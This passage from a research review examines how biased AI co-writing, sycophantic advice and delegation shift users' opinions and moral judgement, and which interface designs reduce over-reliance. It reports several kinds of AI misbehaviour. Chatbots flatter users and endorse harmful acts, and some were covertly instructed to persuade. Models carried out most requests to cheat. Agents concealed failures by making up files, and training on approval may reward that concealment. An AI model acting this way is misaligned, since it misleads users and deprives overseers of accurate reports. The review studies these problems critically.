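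Those odds ratios probably overstate the AI's influence. The assistant continued what people had already written, so someone who began a sentence about loneliness was likely to receive a suggestion about loneliness. But people were randomly assigned the favourable or the critical assistant, and the two groups wrote about different topics, so the AI must have caused at least some of that difference.

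### Why a warning might work in a chat

Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue openly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that AI can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

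In a chat, the user can see who is making each argument and discount it. When a person writes with AI, the argument appears inside her own sentence, and she helps to finish it. This could explain the difference, but none of these experiments compared the two directly. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also divided 1,097 people among several topics and conditions, so they could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may need a warning at the moment a biased suggestion appears.

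### Planted bias, short follow-up and real agreement

All the evidence so far that co-writing shifts opinions comes from deliberately biased assistants. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences the AI suggested supported the intended side. An ordinary assistant would rarely be so one-sided, though a company could build one that was. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The studies of Indian writers and of AI editing show that ordinary models also shift text in particular directions, but they did not test whether the writers' opinions also changed.

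The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Jakesch worked on both sets of experiments and on *Reactive Writers*, so a replication by researchers outside it would be valuable.

The co-writing experiments also don't show how long the shift lasts, because participants gave their opinions soon after writing. A related result suggests that some of it could persist. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which they had told to take a favourable view with some participants. These participants' opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations relative to people who had a balanced discussion, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

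A change of opinion isn't always a loss. A person who changes her mind because she meets a good argument while writing has learned something, and an AI may express her opinion better than she can. But a survey taken a few minutes later can't measure what she would think on reflection. A better test would be to record her opinion beforehand, let her write with the AI, and weeks later show her the best arguments on both sides and ask her again.

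### Eight weeks of covert argument

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues, published in November 2026, is the best evidence on how well hidden persuasion works in everyday use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot was instructed to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used the same chatbot without that instruction, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

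Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with covert argument and 21 points with the open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift (−1.6 to 3.7) includes zero, so covert argument may have had no effect on support for the payment.

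One reason the covert chatbot persuaded people less than the open conversation did is that it seldom raised the subject. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about economics. Rarity does not explain the whole difference, because even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's. A passing remark is a weak argument, and people who were likely to see more of them did not change their minds more. Some people also noticed the attempt, since those with the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

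This is good reason to doubt that a company could quietly change a country's politics through casual chats. It is less reassuring about co-writing, which Velez and colleagues did not test. A person writing about the death penalty has already chosen the subject, so a biased assistant can suggest text favouring one side whenever the writer pauses. The shift of nearly half a point in the standardised-testing experiment is about the same as the effect of the open conversation (0.49 points on a five-point scale) and about ten times the covert effect (0.05). The topics and survey questions differed, so the comparison is rough.

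How much this matters depends on how often people write about the same contested question. Most people rarely do. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that only about 6% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. But the claims assessor writes up to sixty times a day about whether a customer deserves to be paid, and her drafts could lean the same way each time. The effects might add up, though the eight-week experiment gives some reason to expect that they would level off quickly. None of these experiments followed people who used AI at work for months to write about the same kind of judgement.

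## How advice and delegation depart from what users value

The co-writing experiments used deliberately biased assistants. But an AI can also lead people away from what they value when its developer only wanted satisfied users.

### Training on approval

After training a chatbot on a large body of text, its developer usually adjusts it using people's judgements. People say which of two answers they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the preference model scores highly. People make most of these judgements before they have acted on the answer, so the judgements don't show whether anyone was glad of it later.

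Suppose the claims assessor refuses a claim because the customer reported the leak three weeks late. A colleague tells her in front of the team that she was harsh, and they argue. That evening she asks a chatbot whether she was right. The table gives invented figures for how 100 people in her position would react to two possible answers.

| Answer | Like it at once | Glad of it a month later |
|---|---|---|
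| A: She applied the rule correctly, and her colleague was out of line | 70 | 30 |
| B: She applied the rule, but she never asked why the customer was late, and her colleague may have had a point | 50 | 80 |

Training on immediate approval favours A. If the developer also gave a weight w to people's later opinion, A would score 70(1 − w) + 30w and B would score 50(1 − w) + 80w. B would score higher once w exceeded 2/7, or about 29%. The developer could therefore favour B while still giving most of the weight to immediate approval, but would have to ask users for their opinion again weeks later.

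Training can also turn a mild preference into consistent behavior. Suppose the chatbot gives an answer like A 30% of the time, and the developer has it draft eight answers and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. If the preference model always scores answers like A above the others, the user gets one whenever at least one of the eight drafts is like A, which happens 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94% of the time.

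For most requests, the answer that pleases people is also the useful one. Working code, for example, pleases people immediately and still works next month. The pleasing answer and the useful answer differ when people hope for a particular answer and have no quick way to check it, as with personal advice.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on requests for personal advice. In 39% of cases, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do. The models' rate was 48% higher on average, apparently meaning percentage points, which would make it about 87%. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer of every post,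 but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

These rates cover only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action. This matters most for a third set of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Among clear answers, the models' endorsement rate was 47%, but a typical model gave a clear answer to only about 22% of the statements, so it endorsed roughly one in ten overall. The other answers may still have been harmful, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral answer as approval.

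They then ran three experiments on how such answers affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. On seven-point scales, people with the approving chatbot were about one point more convinced that they had been right. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75). They rated the quality of the chatbot's answers about 9% higher and said they were more likely to use it again.

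In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read an approving or a critical reply. The effects on their judgement were larger, and did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or on whether people thought it came from an AI or a human. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after approving ones.

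None of the experiments included a group that received neutral advice or no advice, so we can't tell how much the approving replies hardened people's views and how much the critical replies softened them. In the experiment with real conflicts, the researchers heard only one side, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. But in the Reddit conflicts, readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. Participants still rated the approving replies higher, so a developer who trained a model on those ratings would be training it to flatter.

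### Signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in everyday use by having AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for three kinds of distortion, which they illustrated with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

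| What the AI may distort | The forest example | Most common form in the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | She comes to think the forest is only scrubland | The AI confirms what the user already suspects |
| Value judgements | She cares about the forest but gives way to pressure to put economic needs first | The AI pronounces on someone's character |
| Actions | She has an AI write her public comment, and it misstates her position | The AI writes complete messages for the user to send |

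The study mainly measures the potential for harm. Transcripts seldom show what a user values, so the study used models to identify situations in which a distortion could easily happen, such as when a user hands over a moral decision. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a patient who depends on a doctor for both treatment and an explanation of the illness. That dependence creates a risk, even though the doctor may do exactly what the patient would want.

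Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software.

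Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The study found no such signs for value judgements.

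These counts miss people who never told the chatbot about their regret, so Sharma and colleagues regard them as a probable lower bound. The counts may also include false alarms. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, so the AI could still have rated a mild case as moderate. When real cases are this rare, misclassifying even a small share of the harmless conversations could produce much of the total.

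Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs up than average, in every subject area. The share was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. This fits the example of the two answers, because people withdraw their approval once they notice the harm, and many never notice. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

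Higher ratings for disempowering answers make future models worse only if training passes that preference on. To test this, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, such as a moral verdict where the user could have worked out her own view. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to select among them. Selecting from more answers barely changed how often the selected answer was disempowering. The preference model therefore neither corrected the problem nor amplified it in the way the eight-draft example describes.

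Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the rise continued over several months, so the new models are unlikely to fully explain it. Personal subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Better models may also have given people fewer plain mistakes to complain about, which would have left personal conversations as a larger share of the rated ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

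### Vague instructions and dishonest results

When people delegate a task to an AI, it may do things they would not do themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked 597 people to report ten die rolls that only they could see. The researchers paid one US cent for each point reported, so a person who rolled a 1 could earn six cents by claiming a 6. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it.

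| How people handled the task | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

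A person who turns a dial towards profit can get the machine to misreport die rolls without spelling out the lie, as they would have to if they told it to report every 1 as a 6. Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating easier because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. This explanation remains an inference, since participants' answers about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern. The sums were also tiny, and someone who claimed a 6 every time would gain only about 25 cents on average.

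Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, some for an AI and some for another person. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and those for the AI did not clearly ask for more than those for people. The AI and human helpers differed more in how often they complied. Across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60% to 95%.

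Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current models may refuse more often. But the dial results don't depend on how good the model is, because they measure what people asked for.

It is unclear whether the dial led people away from their values or let them do what they already wanted. In the later experiments, after trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. This suggests that many were uneasy about delegating, though they may have had other reasons for their preference.

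The same thing could happen at the assessor's insurer. A manager who wants to refuse valid claims would have to tell the assessors, and some would object. If he instead sets the claims system a target of cutting payments by 5%, he never has to tell anyone to refuse valid claims. The system may reach the target by refusing claims from customers who have lost their receipts.

### Moral judgement as a skill

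An assessor can object to such refusals only if she notices that they are unfair. In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that moral judgement of this kind is a skill that people acquire and maintain through practice, and she called its loss moral deskilling. As *Rituals and Machines* (2019) explains, the argument has the following steps:

1. People develop moral skills by doing particular things repeatedly, such as caring for patients, and by getting feedback on how they did.
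2. Technology can take over those activities or distort the feedback.
3. People then have fewer chances to practise, and the skill weakens, along with virtues such as compassion that depend on it.

Vallor gives the example of a robot that looks after patients. If the robot talks to patients and comforts them, nurses may lose the ability to do this well. If it only does the heavy lifting, nurses have more time for their patients and may get better at caring. The assessor used to ring customers and hear how a refusal affected them, but she seldom does now that the system drafts her letters.

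Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill as a harm. In their example, someone with GPS can safely forget how to navigate by the stars. Moral judgement is harder to give up safely, because people also need it to evaluate an AI's moral advice, and no independent check can settle whether a refusal was unkind.

A common reply is that good advice can improve moral reasoning. Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, shares Vallor's worry but thinks AI could train people's moral attention by pointing out ethical issues they might miss, provided it leaves the decision to them. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (Vallor, 2017) argues that the only acceptable use of AI is to support people's own moral and intellectual growth.

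Cheng's experiments give the reply some support. The critical answers mentioned the other person's point of view more often than the approving ones did, and people who received critical answers were more willing to apologise. However, these people had a chatbot's help, and nobody tested whether they were better at seeing the other side of their next argument without it.

*Comments on Stichter's The Skillfulness of Virtue* points out that if virtue is a skill, people can learn it only where they get rapid, clear and accurate feedback. Everyday life often doesn't provide this, since the customer who received a harsh letter may never write back. A chatbot can respond within seconds, but flattery is inaccurate feedback, and Cheng's participants often described the flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair". Sycophancy could therefore weaken moral judgement even in people who always make up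 their own minds before they ask.

No long-term study has tested any of this. The *TWCF Project Description*, from a research group at the Australian National University, argues that the technology is too new and too powerful to wait for one. A trial could give one group an AI that delivers verdicts, a second an AI that only asks questions, and a third no AI, then give all three new dilemmas after several months. The answers would be harder to mark than answers to fraction problems, but judges could at least check whether people noticed everyone affected. For now, the case for moral deskilling rests on an analogy with other skills, and the evidence that those skills decay is mixed.

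The organisation may also matter more than the AI. Hovd's *Tools of war and virtue* responds to Vallor's work on the armed forces by pointing to institutional structures as a source of ethical deskilling. *Rituals and Machines* similarly objects that treating virtue as an individual skill makes individuals too responsible for choosing the right technology. For example, an assessor with forty seconds per file can't exercise much moral judgement, with or without AI advice.

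### When a changed value is still one's own

Advice that improves someone's moral judgement will sometimes change what she values. If her own values were the ones she held before the conversation, every friend who changed her mind about what matters would have led her away from them. We can avoid that result by asking what she values on reflection, but then we have to say what reflection must involve.

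One test is whether the assessor would keep her new value if she knew how she came to hold it. Advice from a person or an AI can pass or fail this test. Suppose a colleague tells her that many customers report leaks late because they were in hospital, and she becomes more lenient. She can check the claim, and learning why her colleague mentioned it gives her no reason to become stricter again. If instead months of AI drafts had made her suspicious of late reports, and she then learned that the insurer had tuned the system to save money, she would probably want to reconsider.

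Sharma and colleagues take the stricter view that people must discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering them even if its advice is well intended. This may be too strict, because people have always asked parents, priests and friends what to do, and someone may decide on reflection that she wants an adviser she can defer to. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring is not harmful in itself and that users' higher ratings may partly reflect a real wish to defer.

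One weakness of the test is that whatever changed her values may also have changed how she judges the change. If she thinks it over with the same chatbot, she will probably approve. A lack of regret is weak evidence too, since most of the Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs kept believing them. If she reflected at different times and with different advisers and still held the value, there would be better reason to call it hers. But on some questions, different advisers might lead her to different views that she would be equally happy to keep. There may then be no fact about which view is really hers, though she could still object if someone had hidden their reasons for influencing her.

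### The approval loop

People's approvals at work can also become training data. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this could create a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve weak but polished plans, and training on those approvals makes later plans even more polished.

Tired reviewers who simply approve everything would not have this effect. Suppose alert reviewers approve 90% of sound plans and 30% of weak but smooth ones, while tired reviewers approve every plan. If tired reviewers do half of the reviews, 95% of sound plans and 65% of weak ones are approved. Approval is then a weaker signal of quality, but sound plans are still more likely to receive it.

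The loop gets going only if tired people prefer the weak plans. A sound plan that raises awkward questions may well annoy them. Say they approve 80% of sound plans and 98% of weak ones, and let t be the share of reviews that come from tired people. Sound plans then lead by 60 points among alert reviewers and trail by 18 among tired ones, so weak plans win more approval overall when:

18t > 60(1 − t)

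This happens when t is above about 77%. These figures are also invented. If tired reviewers are less common than that, training would still favour sound plans, but less strongly, and other goals such as speed could more easily outweigh the difference.

There is fairly good evidence that reviewers get tired. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. These studies support the idea that smooth plans win approval, but they don't show that tired people prefer smooth plans to sound ones.

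Developers use human feedback in training, and they often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. Mitchell and colleagues give no figures for how much of this feedback comes from tired people. Some developers are also replacing human ratings with AI ratings, which would weaken the feedback loop but also give people less chance to correct the model.

Earlier research on sycophancy supports the claim that training on approval can make models more pleasing. The test with Claude's preference model is a reason for caution, because that model did not favour disempowering answers. However, the test covered personal advice, not an agent's plans. The last step in the argument, that smoother output makes reviewers less careful, rests mainly on Cheng's finding that people trust agreeable models more. Nobody has measured this effect over several generations of a model.

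Agents may also learn which failures people will miss. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not complete a task made up files or used a different source without saying so. If a reviewer approves such work and the approval enters the training data, training rewards the concealment as well as the result.

Researchers could test the loop by having the same people review an agent's plans when rested and again after several hours of work. They could then train one copy of the model on each set of approvals and ask rested experts which copy produced more weak plans.

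## Interface and model designs that keep people thinking

The claims assessor defers to the AI system partly because her screen shows its recommendation first and makes rejecting it harder than accepting it. The insurer could change both features without altering the model. A developer could also change the model so that it withholds an answer, disagrees with her or prompts her to state what she wants.

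| Design | On the assessor's screen | The step it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | She enters her own decision before the recommendation appears | Anchoring on the AI's answer |
| Delay | The recommendation appears after 30 seconds | Anchoring, if she uses the wait to think |
| Help on request | The recommendation stays hidden until she clicks for it | Accepting advice by default |
| A charge for help | Each click costs her something | Handing over the steps that give her practice |
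| Explanation | A reason appears beside the recommendation | Accepting it without checking |
| Hint | The system tells her to look at the skirting board | Copying an answer instead of working it out |
| Differing suggestions | She sees a strict draft and a lenient one | Taking the AI's position as her own |

### Thinking before the AI answers

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think for themselves before or while they see the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

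Some people saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | Meals the AI got wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, with no significant difference among the three versions. But on meals where the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. Users rated the forcing designs slightly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but not more demanding.

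Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, so people must have lost on the AI's correct suggestions about what they gained on its wrong ones. The averages imply that when the AI was right, they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. If a is the AI's accuracy and both effects stay the same, forcing helps only when:

0.19(1 − a) > 0.05a

This holds when a is below about 79%. With a system that is right 95% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly four points. The calculation is rough because the experiment did not test the five-point loss directly, but it suggests that the insurer should add the extra step only to files the system is more likely to get wrong, such as those with blurred photographs.

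Thinking first also takes time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents and asked them to write an essay justifying a civic decision. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and the researchers varied when participants could use a GPT-4o chatbot. The essay score depended mainly on the number of valid arguments.

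| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall of the documents, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, people who had to start alone and got the chatbot late did significantly worse than those who had it from the start. With 30 minutes, those who started alone scored about a point higher, but the difference between any two of those groups could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the effect of when people get the chatbot depends on how much time they have (p < 0.001). People who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less than people who never had it.

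In the longer task, essays written with late access were also less one-sided than the unaided ones, and contained about as many arguments. An assessor with forty seconds per file can't expect this benefit, and making her answer first might only hurry her more.

A fixed delay holds up people who have already thought about the task and lets others sit idle. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative on people writing about the four-day working week. One group had a chatbot that offered questions and guidance, and would draft text only after a classifier had found a position and a supporting argument in the writer's own essay. Another group had an ordinary chatbot from the start. Everyone then worked without AI to judge eight AI-written passages, half of which were flawed. The full experiment had 398 participants.

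| | Ordinary chatbot | Drafting locked at first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% |
| Time spent writing | 23 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Effort, on a seven-point scale | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Time spent judging passages | 22 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Flaws found and correctly classified | 38% | 44% |

The lock made people work harder on the essay but not longer overall, and they were no less satisfied with the result. The difference in the last row could be due to chance. Su and colleagues stress that people with the lock correctly classified 90% of the flaws they noticed, compared with 78% for the other group, but the two groups may have noticed different flaws.

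The condition for unlocking may matter less than the kind of chatbot people start with. A third group got the drafting feature on a timer, regardless of what they had written, and copied about as little from the AI (25%) as the group that had to meet a condition to unlock it. Both groups started with a chatbot that would not write the essay, and they sent it about 80% of their prompts. However, the researchers recruited the timer group separately, and 34 of its 94 members never got the feature, 14 of them because of a fault in the timer.

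Making people click a button to see AI advice is the lightest kind of forcing, and it may do little to get them to admit that they don't know when they should. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer difficult questions. Access to AI nearly eliminated refusals, whether people had to ask for its advice or saw it automatically. People with access to AI were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident.

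The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show how people would perform in everyday use. The lack of "I don't know" answers is more worrying, because an assessor who can't judge a photograph should ring the customer. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors made people using AI more willing to decline to answer, but still far less willing than people without it.

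Cognitive forcing can also be applied to an agent's plan before the user approves it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some people answered multiple-choice questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. In separate interviews, the questions about assumptions often led people to return to source material they had skipped.

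People who answered the assumption questions accepted the fewest flawed plans. The difference was statistically significant compared with people who did the what-if exercise, but not compared with people who did neither. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks seems to show the opposite, with the assumption questions halving the odds of an accurate judgement (odds ratio 0.45). But that analysis reverses the order of all four groups and makes the flawed plans look easier to judge than the sound ones, so Ghosh and colleagues may have coded accurate answers as inaccurate. If they did, people judged plans more accurately with the assumption questions than with no questions, but the published results aren't enough to confirm this.

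### Charging for help

A small charge discourages people from handing over work they could do themselves. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Belem and colleagues had 124 people put six objects in order using logical clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. Each request for help revealed one object's position and cost some people 0.1 points and others 0.18 (about 1.5 and 2.7 cents of their bonus).

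The researchers assigned these prices at random. People with cheap help asked for it 6.7 times on average, compared with 3.3 times for people with expensive help, though the evidence for a difference is weak (one-sided p < 0.10). Once the AI was gone, all the groups were equally accurate, but having had cheap help seems to have made people slower. Those who had had it took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the expensive-help group and 92 for people who never had AI.

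In a separate comparison, people who had chosen to ask placed 3.4 objects correctly per minute afterwards, while people who had never asked placed 3.9. This is only a correlation, since people who found the puzzles hard had more reason to ask.

The number of requests no longer predicted improvement once the analysis accounted for starting ability. The share of time people spent working alone before asking did predict it, but only weakly. That link may not be causal, because people who enjoy puzzles may both keep trying and learn more. If it is causal, a better charge for requests would start high and fall as someone works on a problem, which would discourage early requests without penalising people who are stuck.

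### When explanations help and when they persuade

Explanations are meant to help people catch bad recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. If an arrow points to a brown stain, the assessor can check it in seconds. A paragraph on how slow leaks develop gives her more to read without showing whether this pipe leaked slowly.

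Written reasons for an AI's recommendation can even increase deference to it. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, September 2026) reported on a study in which 228 people, 72 experts and 156 community members, screened 48 health-equity proposals for a social-innovation competition. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had described the study in a 2025 draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, and a 2025 conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. Some screeners worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

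Across 3,002 decisions, according to the conference paper, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject. Adding rationales raised agreement further but did not improve decisions more than recommendations alone did. The conference paper reports that screeners with either kind of AI help outperformed those working alone, but the newer version that Wright quotes reports an improvement only for recommendations without rationales.

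Wright also reports that the rationales led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The panel's opinion is a reasonable standard, but we can't tell from it which proposals would have succeeded. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) covers a Nature Medicine study of primary-care doctors and laypeople that also found explanations may do more harm than good in some situations.

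SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) discusses experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. This result is more dramatic but needs caution, because in August 2026 the researchers revised their paper to report that differences in error recovery between the types of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). They also dropped "persuasion" from the title and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere.

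Contrastive explanations give reasons for the system's answer over the one the person probably has in mind. If the system attributes damage to a slow leak, it might tell the assessor that the wet ceiling looks like a burst pipe but that the stain on the skirting board is months old. She then learns which clue separates the two cases. Ghosh and colleagues describe earlier research in which such explanations reduced over-reliance and sometimes supported longer-term learning, with no loss of immediate accuracy. The risk is that when the system is wrong, its explanation will counter her best objection before she raises it.

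Another approach is to phrase the explanation as a question, such as "Could a pipe that burst yesterday have left a brown stain?" *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people made better judgments when they received an assessment phrased as a question than when they received an explanation or no feedback.

### Hints and study modes

Hints are meant to prevent never-skilling by leaving part of the problem to the learner, but the evidence for them is mixed. The guided tutor in the Turkish school avoided the harm of an ordinary chatbot but did not raise exam scores. In an earlier logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who could reveal only one position seemed to do worse later, though the effect was statistically significant only among those who had started out slow or inaccurate. These people may not have known enough to build on such a small hint.

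AI help may work better after people have made a serious attempt at the problem themselves. Zhi and colleagues describe an experiment on mathematics practice in which AI explanations raised test scores most when students had tried the problem first. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which novice programmers had to set out their reasoning step by step before they received the AI's code. This requirement kept them engaged and prevented passive copying. Both designs make each problem take longer, but learners can use the extra time to practise.

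OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer study modes, in which a chatbot asks questions and guides the user towards an answer. The restricted chatbot that Su and colleagues tested used the instructions behind Google's version, Guided Learning. Their experiment only partly evaluates Guided Learning, because it measured how people wrote and judged passages, not what they learned. It also isn't independent, since most of the researchers worked at Google.

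Students can also leave a study mode whenever they want the answer. In Su's experiment, 46 of the 98 people who unlocked the drafting feature used it. The other 52 may have preferred the guidance or just stayed with the mode already on the screen. A student with a deadline has more reason to switch.

Liu and colleagues argue that developers should train models to build people's long-term competence as well as complete the task. They compare this to mentoring a student who keeps bringing coding problems. A good mentor eventually notices that the student is coming to rely on help, and talks to them about practice. A chatbot could do the same only if it remembered earlier sessions and could tell a student from a professional who just needs the code.

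### Helping users get what they value

Few of these designs address value misalignment. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most research on over-reliance concerns decisions with right and wrong answers. A system can help the assessor classify every leak correctly and still send letters she would be ashamed of.

A developer who has trained a chatbot to be less sycophantic, for example by using people's later opinions, can check the result by describing the same dispute to it from each side. If the chatbot tells an assessor that she was right to refuse a late claim, then tells her colleague that he was right to object, it is flattering at least one of them. If it tells both that they were wrong, the developer may have overcorrected. But in some disputes both people are at fault, so the developer needs to look for a pattern over many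 disputes.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models, that tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage reliance those people would not endorse on reflection. That is close to the standard for value misalignment used here, but it is a statement of what Anthropic wants rather than evidence of how Claude behaves. The analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations can't show whether the constitution worked, because those conversations took place in December 2025. Repeating the analysis on later conversations would help, although any difference could also reflect other changes in the models and their users.

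A model can also help users work out what they want before it writes anything. The claims system could ask the assessor whether a letter should be firm or sympathetic, so that she doesn't adopt its default tone by accident. Su's locked chatbot similarly made writers state a position first. These writers kept less of the AI's text, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more comfortable putting their names to the essay. The experiment did not measure whether the essays better reflected the writers' beliefs.

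In *Framing an AI with Values*, writers learned about values that an AI may have and, according to the paper's title, then relied on it less. This looks more promising than the general warnings about bias that failed in the co-writing experiments. But a writer who relies less on the AI may still keep sentences that misstate her view, so lower reliance doesn't show that the text matches her values more closely.

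Offering several suggestions gives people a choice only if the suggestions really differ. Five AI story ideas from near-identical prompts made writers' stories more alike, while plots the AI wrote in the roles of different invented characters apparently did not. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which seeing many AI examples made a group's ideas more varied but did not significantly change how creative each person was.

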